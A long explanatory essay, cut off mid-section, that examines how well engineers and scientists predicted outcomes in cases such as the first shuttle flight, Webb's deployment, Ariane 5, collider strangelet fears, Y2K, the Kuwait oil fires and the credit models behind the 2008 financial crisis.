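The Space Shuttle carried a crew on its first flight to orbit, on April 12, 1981. Dethloff's *The Space Shuttle's First Flight* explains that NASA had designed the controls for people, so an uncrewed flight would not truly have tested them. NASA had dropped a shuttle from a Boeing 747 for five glides in 1977 and fired the main engines more than 650 times on the ground, but nobody had launched the whole vehicle or flown a shuttle back from orbit.

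Wind tunnels could not fully reproduce the shuttle's return to Earth, so engineers estimated how wrong their predictions might be. Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* how they compared predictions with flight results for earlier aircraft of similar shape and used the differences to set the largest plausible errors. Nine numbers described how the shuttle would react to sideways motion and to its rudder and ailerons, the control surfaces for turning and rolling. Setting each number at its highest or lowest value gave 512 combinations at every speed. The team could not simulate them all, so it chose 26 dangerous ones.

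Pilots then flew almost 600 simulated descents, which exposed several serious problems. Such simulations led engineers to use small thrusters instead of the ailerons to start turns during the fastest part of the descent. For the first flight, they also restricted the shuttle's balance and angle, and planned only the turns it needed to reach the runway.

But during the real descent, the nose tended to pitch up more at high speed than they had predicted. To hold it down, the *body flap*, a hinged panel below the engines, had to swing down 16 degrees, twice as far as expected. It could go only about 6 degrees further.

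Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, traced the error to the air around the shuttle, which became so hot at about 24 times the speed of sound that its molecules broke apart. This reduced the pressure under the tail, so the tail sank and the nose rose. The air in the wind tunnels had been too cool for this to happen. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) reports that calculations which included this chemistry came within 10% of the flap's real position. Before the flight, engineers had considered the effect but had too little reliable data to correct their prediction, so they deliberately allowed for a larger error, and that margin saved the shuttle.

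They had less control over what happened at launch. When solid rocket boosters ignite, their exhaust pushes against the air in the launch pad and sends a pressure wave up the vehicle. Engineers had predicted the wave from tests of a 6.4% scale model, but *Development of space shuttle ignition overpressure environment and correlation with flight data* (Lai, 1983) reports that the real one was much more severe. *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment* (Wu and Zipay, 2021) gives cockpit accelerations of up to 3.5 times gravity. The wave permanently bent a strut holding a propellant tank in the nose. Wu and Zipay calculate that buckling the strut would have taken a steady 5.4 times gravity, so the tank and its supports must have magnified the jolt.

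The wave also pushed the body flap well past the point where it should have damaged the hydraulics, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*. The flap survived because it was tougher than its designers had intended. John Young, the commander, later said that he would have ejected if he had known how far the flap had moved. For the second flight, engineers strengthened the struts and sprayed more water into the launch pad to weaken the wave. They developed the water system using a redesigned version of the scale model that had misled them.

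### Unfolding the Webb telescope

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope on December 25, 2021, folded to fit inside its rocket. It had to unfold on its way to a point about a million miles from Earth, where no crew could repair it. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans et al., 2022) counts 344 *single points of failure*, items with no backup whose failure would probably have ended the $10 billion mission.

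If each item works with probability p and the failures are independent, then

chance that all 344 work = p³⁴⁴

| Reliability of each item | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 71% |
| 99.99% | 97% |
| 99.997% | 99% |

For the James Webb Space Telescope to have a 99% chance of success, each of its single points of failure could have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing. Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) quotes a NASA official as saying that a Mars landing has about a third as many single points of failure. If each of those roughly 115 items were 99.9% reliable, they would all work 89% of the time.

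The mission's own estimates were less reassuring than the final row of the table. Webb had 178 electrically triggered release devices, 107 of which held its folded sunshield in place. Under cautious assumptions, Kalia and colleagues estimated that each device was 99.94% to 99.96% reliable. If all 178 had to work, the chance of success was 90 to 93%, before counting any other part that could fail. The supplier's estimates were higher, but they didn't use data from tests or past use.

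The formula also assumes that items fail independently, but one bad batch or misunderstood instruction could disable many at once. Shared causes don't always make a mission less likely to succeed, because at the same average failure rate, clustered failures spoil fewer missions. However, someone who tests parts one at a time may miss the shared cause and set the failure rate too low.

Tests of the assembled telescope found faults of this kind. Dozens of screws came loose from the sunshield during vibration tests in 2018. A release device failed in late 2019, and the supplier redesigned it. Engineers then wrote detailed checks for each step of assembly and inspected about 600 points at the launch site. They had also practiced the unfolding on the ground, but gravity pulled on the thin sunshield there, and the first complete unfolding in weightlessness took place after launch.

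Every release worked. National Geographic's *Relief as NASA's most powerful space telescope finishes risky unfolding* mentions only small problems, such as motors that ran warmer than expected. This success is weak evidence about how safe the design was, because a design with a 99% chance of success was only 1.4 times as likely to produce it as one with a 71% chance.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and Ariane 5

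The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had correctly calculated that it could resist the steady sideways push of much stronger winds, but he assumed that only the steady push mattered. When the deck began to twist, its movement changed the airflow around it, and the air then pushed in time with the twisting and made it grow, an effect engineers call *flutter*.

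Moisseiff's method had worked for heavier and stiffer bridges. The girders that stiffened the Tacoma deck were 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350, compared with 1 to 168 for the Golden Gate Bridge. The theory left out flutter for both bridges, but this mattered much more for Tacoma's light, flexible deck.

Wind tunnel tests could have revealed the problem. The deck moved up and down so much from the beginning that the engineer Frederick Farquharson built models to study the motion. He finished his tests five days before the collapse and suggested reshaping the sides of the deck or cutting holes in them, but there was no time to do either. Engineers tested models of the replacement bridge in a wind tunnel before building it.

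The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into flight on June 4, 1996. It carried two identical navigation computers, one as a backup, with software from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds afterward. This had been useful on earlier Arianes if a countdown stopped late, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

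*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the rocket's destruction to a software error. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit. The backup computer shut down, and the active one did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The rocket's main computer then mistook an error report for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

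The backup was useless because it had the same flaw. If each computer had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a flight, both would break down on about one flight in a million. But a number that triggered the shared flaw would stop both every time.

Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and left them unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path. In full simulations of the flight, engineers replaced the navigation computers with software models, partly because they regarded the real ones as already proven. Feeding simulated motion signals to a real navigation computer on the ground would have exposed the fault.

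### How far analysis replaced a full trial

None of the successes came from theory alone. The Hiroshima bomb came closest, but its designers had test-fired the gun, measured the critical mass and seen a plutonium bomb explode three weeks earlier. Analysis let them skip only a test of the complete weapon. Even Chicago Pile-1, whose behavior Fermi predicted well, followed about thirty test piles.

Partial tests were a good substitute only when they reproduced the conditions that mattered. The Saturn fuel lines were strong enough in humid air, and the Ariane software worked on Ariane 4's path. Engineers needed some understanding of what had changed to know that these results would not carry over. Mueller had that understanding when he saw that a rocket with dummy stages would bend differently.

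Margins helped when the system could respond gradually to an error. The shuttle's flap could swing further than planned, and operators at Hanford could load extra fuel. But Ariane's computers worked normally until one number passed its limit, and then shut down completely. A margin also has to cover the right danger. The Tacoma bridge had more than enough strength to withstand a steady wind, but that didn't stop it from twisting.

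## Technology alarms that did not come true

Most disasters predicted from a new technology can occur only if several steps all happen. A dangerous microbe, for example, must leave the laboratory, survive outside and infect people before it can cause an epidemic. When a predicted disaster doesn't come, it helps to know which step didn't happen, because the same fear might be justified next time if that step could happen then.

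### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to DNA from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. According to AI Impacts, other biologists talked him out of it because the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines, spread from person to person and carry tumor genes into human cells.

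The evidence covered only the two ends of this chain. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and the virus causes tumors in rodents. But nobody knew whether a laboratory strain could survive among the bacteria already in the gut, or whether the viral genes could get from a bacterium into a human cell. Unlike the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition, biologists had no theory that could answer these questions. In 2015 Berg recalled that his committee had privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

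Biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium even though some disagreed with it. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers, policymakers and twelve journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules and to forbid experiments with highly dangerous microbes or toxic genes. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding.

Later tests showed that the middle steps in this chain of events were unlikely. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it usually died out within days. American researchers also put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli*, and mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. The safety rules were not the reason for these results, because the researchers deliberately exposed the volunteers and the mice. The alarm was therefore false for most of the experiments that worried people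 in 1974, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

The general idea that adding a gene can make a microbe more dangerous was correct. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added one gene to the mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed even many vaccinated mice.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if these machines could feed on ordinary plants and soil, they might multiply out of control and consume the living world. People came to call this "gray goo".

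Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be about 69 billion of them, and after two days they would outweigh the earth if they didn't run out of material. The arithmetic is right, but *E. coli* can double almost as fast and has never come close to covering the earth, because it runs out of food and other organisms eat it. The alarm therefore depended on machines finding fuel and raw materials in the wild much better than bacteria do. Drexler had no measurements of that, since nobody had built such a machine. His best evidence was that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things from instructions.

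The chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular assemblers were impossible because the tools for gripping atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place them precisely. Drexler replied that enzymes assemble molecules without such tools. Neither had a working device as evidence.

Drexler revised the warning himself in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. A factory could use tiny machines fixed in place, which would stop working without a supply of special chemicals and outside instructions. Someone could still try to build a runaway replicator, but it would be difficult and have little commercial use, so one was unlikely to arise by accident. Drexler and Phoenix were more worried about people using the technology to make weapons.

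The prediction relied on the mistaken assumption that useful nanotechnology would include self-replicating machines able to survive on their own. The rest of the prediction is unresolved, because no experiment has shown whether such machines are possible.

### Collider disasters

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A magazine reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek's reply. He dismissed that danger but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that collisions could produce *strangelets*, small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. Newspapers and broadcasters took up the story, and the laboratory's director asked Wilczek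 and three other physicists to review the risks.

A strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, could be dangerous if it were negatively charged. It would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, strangelets must last long enough to do harm, their stable form must be negative, and the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) must be able to make them. Nobody had found strange matter, and theory suggested that strangelets would fall apart and that their stable form would be positive. The collisions would also be far too hot for strangelets to form easily. An estimate that deliberately overstated the risk gave one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce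 only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

The reviewers also had evidence from *cosmic rays*, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for about five billion years, so if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. The same reasoning applies to the fear that a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy the universe. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected the earth. If none of them caused a disaster, the chance that RHIC would is at most about 2 × 10¹¹/10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The AI Impacts article objects that nobody would be alive to notice such a disaster, which makes this bound less convincing. The objection is much weaker for the Moon, since people on the earth could have seen that it was gone.

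The Moon also differs from the experiment in how the nuclei collide. At RHIC two nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so the strangelet would fly into the soil and probably break up. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that strangelets were a million times less likely to survive on the Moon. The Moon's 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei then count as 10²² trials, and the upper limit on RHIC's risk is 2 × 10¹¹/10²², or 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

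That result covers collisions of iron at lower energies than RHIC's. The Moon has had far fewer collisions at RHIC's energy, and fewer still involving nuclei as heavy as gold. Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rujula and Ulrich Heinz instead based their argument on collisions in open space, where nuclei sometimes meet head-on. A strangelet made there could end up in a new star and destroy it in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years.

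| Evidence | Upper limit on RHIC's risk over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 | No useful limit |

The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent did in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Dar's group had called its limit "safe and stringent". Kent replied that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. He also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance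 per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, that standard would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations.

De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent is more convincing, because whether a tiny probability is reassuring depends on what is at stake. Dar's group had also claimed that its limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million times the planned ten years, and multiplying the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ by 50 million gives 1, so the limit would allow near-certain destruction at some point. Jaffe and colleagues had at first described a limit of about one in 10,000 as a comfortable margin. After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the remark, lowered the limit tenfold and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

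These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent stressed that the true risk might be exactly zero, and he did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets. The limits are weak because few natural collisions exactly match the experiment, which is not evidence of danger. Kent (2000) also examined loopholes in the limits in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. For instance, a strangelet that decayed after a second would never reach a star but could still do harm at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues answered that such loopholes require contrived physics and do not make strangelets easier to produce. The case for safety rested mostly on theory, with partial support from the Moon's survival.

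Similar fears arose over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, and Wagner sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it. The main worry this time was tiny black holes. The earth's survival under cosmic rays did not rule out this danger, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the earth, while a slow one made by the collider might stay. Physicists therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes yet have survived for ages.

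RHIC began colliding gold in 2000 and the LHC started in 2008, and neither has produced a dangerous object, which was the first step in the feared disaster. Safe operation by itself is weak evidence that the risk was below one in 100,000, because a machine with a risk that high would almost certainly have run safely too.

### The famine forecasts of 1968

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. World population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate that would double it in 35 years, and he did not believe harvests could keep up.

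The population figures were well measured, and there was recent evidence of trouble with food. India had suffered two severe droughts and imported about ten million tonnes of grain in 1966. Ehrlich doubted that India would ever feed itself.

The forecast failed because harvests grew much faster than he expected. Plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavier heads of grain without falling over. With the new seed, more fertilizer and better irrigation, India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The famines that did occur in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, killed a few million people. Since the early 1960s, world population has more than doubled, while the cereal harvest has more than tripled.

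Ehrlich was nearly right about population, which took a little over 40 years to double. His mistake was to combine a measured trend in population with a guess about food. Some evidence against that guess was already available, because Indian farmers were planting the new wheat before his book came out.

People averted the famine, as Ehrlich's defenders sometimes say, but his prediction was still wrong because he had said that no emergency program could prevent the deaths. Breeders had begun their work in the 1940s, so his warning didn't prompt it. A more modest claim, that many people would starve unless harvests rose quickly, would have been reasonable.

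### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991 Iraqi forces leaving Kuwait set fire to about 600 oil wells and other facilities. That January the astronomer Carl Sagan had said on American television that such fires might act like the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year. Discover (1992) reports that he expected crop failures in South Asia and perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The main concern was that smoke might prevent the Asian interior from heating up in summer, which the monsoon depends on.

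The comparison with Tambora assumed that the smoke would rise into the stratosphere. Rain soon clears particles from the lower atmosphere, which also undermined the global cooling forecast of 1971. Particles in the stratosphere last from one to several years and spread around the world, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Sagan and his colleagues expected the black smoke to absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and climb further, a process called *self-lofting*.

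The warning in the broadcast was more severe than the calculation behind it. Sagan's colleague Richard Turco found that smoke might rise to just below the stratosphere. Rain would slowly remove it, but the fires might burn for up to three years and keep replacing it. He expected the Middle East to cool by up to 3°C.

Other scientists forecast much smaller effects. Richard Small, at a California research company, thought most of the smoke would rise only about 3 kilometers. Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991), in *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, also expected it to stay within the lowest few kilometers. They forecast that days would be about 10°C cooler within 200 kilometers of the fires and that the monsoon would vary no more than it does in ordinary years. Their model used satellite observations of the actual smoke.

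Research aircraft flew through the smoke from the Kuwait oil fires in May and June 1991. Hobbs and Radke report in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that they never found it above about 6 kilometers, even 1,600 kilometers downwind. The stratosphere there begins at about 13 kilometers. The smoke rose somewhat as sunlight warmed it, but the fires were too weak to push it through the stable layers of air above. They also produced only a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case forecasts. The smoke was paler than expected, and its particles attracted water, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days.

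The local forecasts were largely correct. Temperatures in Kuwait fell as much as 11°C below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the global forecast was a false alarm, mainly because the smoke did not rise high enough or last long enough. The monsoon arrived, and firefighters put out the last burning well on November 6.

### What the fires show about nuclear winter

Sagan and Turco had adapted their methods from work on *nuclear winter*, the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would darken the sky and chill the earth for months or years. Critics therefore cite the Kuwait fires as evidence against the hypothesis. The fires tested some of its assumptions. Earlier calculations had assumed that burning oil turns 3 to 10% of its mass into soot, but Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6% and 2.8% over two burning pools of oil, the kind of fire they thought most relevant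 to a nuclear war. But the smoke from such pools was darker than the mixed city smoke in the calculations, and darker smoke absorbs more sunlight.

The Kuwait oil fires produced too little soot to be a good test of the effects of a nuclear war. The wells emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, which would have totaled roughly 0.9 million tonnes if that rate had continued until November. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 million tonnes of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for one between the United States and Russia.

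The burning wells were an even worse test of how high smoke would rise, because they were separate small fires, whereas fires across a city can merge into a firestorm with a single powerful column of rising air. The smoke from Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers. Wildfire smoke has since risen higher. In *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke*, Peterson, Campbell and colleagues (2018) found that fires in western North America in August 2017 put as much smoke into the lower stratosphere as a moderate volcanic eruption. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometers in about two months, so self-lofting can carry smoke much higher once it starts high enough.

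It is still uncertain how much smoke from a burning city would reach the stratosphere. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that smoke gets that high only if water vapor in the rising air condenses and adds its heat to the fire's. The height therefore depends on the weather as well as on what burns. In other simulations reviewed by the National Academies, smoke that rose only 2 to 4 kilometers had a negligible effect on climate.

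Models agree much better on what happens after smoke reaches the stratosphere. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which a regional war cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, and Russia by about 5°C, with effects lasting about six years. But a simulation that begins with a chosen amount of soot, as those for India and Pakistan do, can't show whether a war would put that much soot into the stratosphere.

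Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He suspects the laboratories of defending their institutional interests. That is a reason to check their assumptions, but the university scientists have political commitments too, and neither side's motives are evidence about how high smoke would rise. Nuclear winter is still an unresolved prediction. The Kuwait oil fires showed that large, smoky fires don't always have global effects, but burning cities could behave differently.

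### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program that subtracted 65 from 00 might give the age of someone born in 1965 as −65. Engineers warned that such errors could disrupt banks, hospitals and power grids. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered failures occurred when the date came.

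Many people concluded that the alarm had been false. They could point to Italy and Russia, which started repairs late and spent relatively little on them but had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that companies elsewhere had already made.

The Y2K bug was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail, so they could partly test the prediction, which most forecasters cannot do. Some of the errors they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

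Nobody knows how much would have gone wrong without the Y2K repairs. The failures that did occur were in systems that engineers had overlooked or considered unimportant, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in the systems repaired first. A fair test would have required similar banks or hospitals to leave their software unrepaired, and few managers would have agreed to that. The faults were real, and repairing them averted at least some harm. There was much less evidence for the more dramatic claims, such as planes falling from the sky, but we can't tell how wrong they were from the lack of major failures on New Year's Day.

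### The European review of alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count such cases is Hansen and Tickner's 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, in which they accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as truly false. The four were warnings about swine flu, the artificial sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food, and a fungus that attacked American corn. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague had collected the 88 cases for an earlier study by interviewing experts on regulation and searching writings on science policy for warnings that someone had called false.

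The reviewers agreed with the critics in four of the 88 cases the critics had raised, or about 5%. This is not an estimate of how often warnings are false, because the critics did not choose cases at random. They may have picked cases that suited an argument against regulation, including some with little evidence behind them, and they had no reason to list mistakes that everyone had forgotten.

The reviewers' own views may also have affected the count. The agency published the review in a report that argued for acting earlier on warnings, and the reviewers decided for themselves which cases qualified. Requiring high confidence is reasonable for any single case, but it makes the count of false alarms too low if some of the unsettled risks turn out not to exist. The review is good evidence that critics have often called an alarm false too soon. It could not have counted the alarms about colliders,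 nanomachines or the Kuwait fires, because they led to no regulation.

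## Warnings and reassuring risk models before the 2008 financial crisis

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks and credit rating agencies relied on mathematical models that made a large class of investments look almost free of risk. A few economists warned, mostly in words rather than mathematics, that the financial system was becoming fragile. The models were badly wrong. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of $1.4 trillion in losses, more than half of them on securities made from mortgages and other debts.

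### Pools and tranches

A bank that lends to a home buyer can keep the mortgage or sell it. American lenders sold many of theirs to firms that combined thousands of mortgages in a pool and sold investors the right to the payments. The firms divided these rights into *tranches*, ranked by the order in which they take losses. If borrowers stop paying, the owners of the lowest tranche bear all the losses until their tranche is worthless, and then the next tranche starts to lose. Lower tranches pay more interest to make up for the risk.

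*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1 but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do.

| | Junior claim fails | Senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults are independent | 19% | 1% |
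| Bonds always default together | 10% | 10% |

The average risk is 10% in both rows, so tranches move risk from the senior claim to the junior one without removing any. They can do this only if *default correlation*, the tendency of borrowers to default together, is low. With three independent bonds, the three claims fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds. About 60% of securities made this way had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

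Banks then repeated the process. A *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of bonds or other debts divided into tranches. From about 2000, banks increasingly filled CDOs with the middle tranches of *subprime* mortgage securities, which are backed by loans to people with poor credit. This second round made mistakes in estimating default risk much more costly. Coval and colleagues simulated bonds with a 5% chance of default, then raised that chance to 10%. The AAA-rated senior tranche of an ordinary CDO lost 0.01% of its expected value, while an AAA-rated middle tranche of a CDO made from other CDOs lost half.

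### Estimating how often borrowers default together

The rating agencies estimated these risks with a family of models called *Gaussian copulas*. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the first one in finance to Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it between 1987 and 1991. In its simplest form, each borrower's financial health is the sum of a part that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and a part of its own. Both parts follow a bell curve, and a borrower whose total falls below a certain level defaults. In a very large pool of similar loans,

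chance that more than a share x defaults = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x))/√ρ]

where p is each loan's chance of default, ρ is the correlation, N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and N⁻¹ is the inverse of N.

Suppose each loan has a 2% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if more than 30% of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a loss is about one in two million. With 0.3 it is about one in 600, and with 0.8 about one in 50.

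The correlation therefore mattered a great deal, but there was little evidence about it. Modelers could estimate the correlation between companies from how their share prices moved together, whereas mortgage securities rarely traded and had rarely defaulted. The rating agency Standard & Poor's used 0.3 for securities backed by the same kind of loan, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used a similar one. These figures even looked cautious compared with a study cited by MacKenzie, which found an average correlation of only 0.06 between losses on pools of American mortgages from 1995 to 2002.

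Those figures came from a housing boom. While house prices are rising, borrowers who can't keep up their payments can sell the house or take out a new loan. Few default, and those who do usually default for personal reasons, such as illness. When prices fall across the country, borrowers everywhere lose both options at the same time. The boom had therefore made both the default rate and the correlation between defaults look low. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, so their history included just one mild recession and almost no period of falling house prices.

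In 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers calculated that new subprime securities rated BBB, the lowest main grade that many investors could buy, were at risk of a downgrade if house price growth merely slowed to 5% (Cordell, Huang and Williams, *Collateral Damage*, 2012).

The agencies also counted the benefit of diversification twice. One group rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for holding mortgages from many regions. A separate group rated the CDOs and gave them credit again for combining many securities. But each security already held mortgages from across the country, so combining them did little to protect against a national fall in house prices.

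### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed in its CDO software with what happened to American subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Rating | Assumed over three years | Actual by July 2009 | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

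The periods don't match exactly, since some securities were four years old by then and others less than two, but that can't explain hundredfold errors. Most AAA subprime securities had not defaulted by 2009. The AAA tranches of CDOs did far worse, because many of these CDOs consisted mainly of BBB securities. In early 2007 most analysts expected losses of 3 to 5% on subprime mortgages, and losses of about 8% were enough to wipe out the BBB securities. Cordell and colleagues estimate that investors would eventually lose an average of 55% on the senior AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs and 80% on the junior ones.

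### Did one formula cause the crisis?

In the widely read magazine article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed the crisis largely on David X. Li, who had extended the Gaussian copula to model when companies would default as well as whether they would. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, tested this claim with 114 interviews, mostly with people who worked in these markets. They found that the departments that used Li's kind of model most heavily lost around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. By contrast, Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion. The agencies that rated those CDOs had only partly adopted Li's version of the copula.

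MacKenzie and Spears consider three other causes much more important: the agencies' division into separate groups, default rates estimated from good years, and the decision to treat mortgage securities much like corporate bonds.

Five of the modelers gave their opinion of the formula before the crisis. Four were critical, and the fifth, who defended it, admitted that it underestimated extreme events. This is a small sample, but hindsight could not have influenced their views. Modelers still used the formula because their banks' accountants and auditors accepted it. With the standard model, a bank could record the expected profit from a ten-year deal on the first day and pay the trader a bonus from it.

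Other people deliberately exploited the agencies' models. Two interviewees had used software to find the highest-yielding securities, usually the riskiest, that would still produce enough AAA tranches. The more people relied on the ratings, the more profitable this became and the less accurate the ratings were. Griffin and Tang found that one agency also made generous adjustments to its model's results. If it had followed its model and its own default standards, its AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

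Salmon's claim is still partly true. An interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have made CDOs of middle-tranche mortgage securities unprofitable to create. The boom in these CDOs therefore depended on the correlation people put into the formula, rather than on a flaw in Li's mathematics.

### Value at risk and forced selling

Banks measured the risk of everyday trading with *value at risk*, the loss they expected to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of shares, and the daily changes in their value have a standard deviation of 1%, or $10 million. If those changes follow a bell curve, the bank's value at risk is 2.33 times $10 million, or about $23 million. This figure doesn't show how much more the bank could lose on the worst 1% of days. Banks usually calculated value at risk from the previous few years of prices,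 so it was lowest after a long calm period.

International rules already let banks use such models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. In 2001 regulators proposed a larger role for models and credit ratings. Jón Danielsson and six colleagues, several of them at the London School of Economics, objected in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that the rules could cause crashes. The models treated price changes as independent of what banks did, although banks' own trades also move prices.

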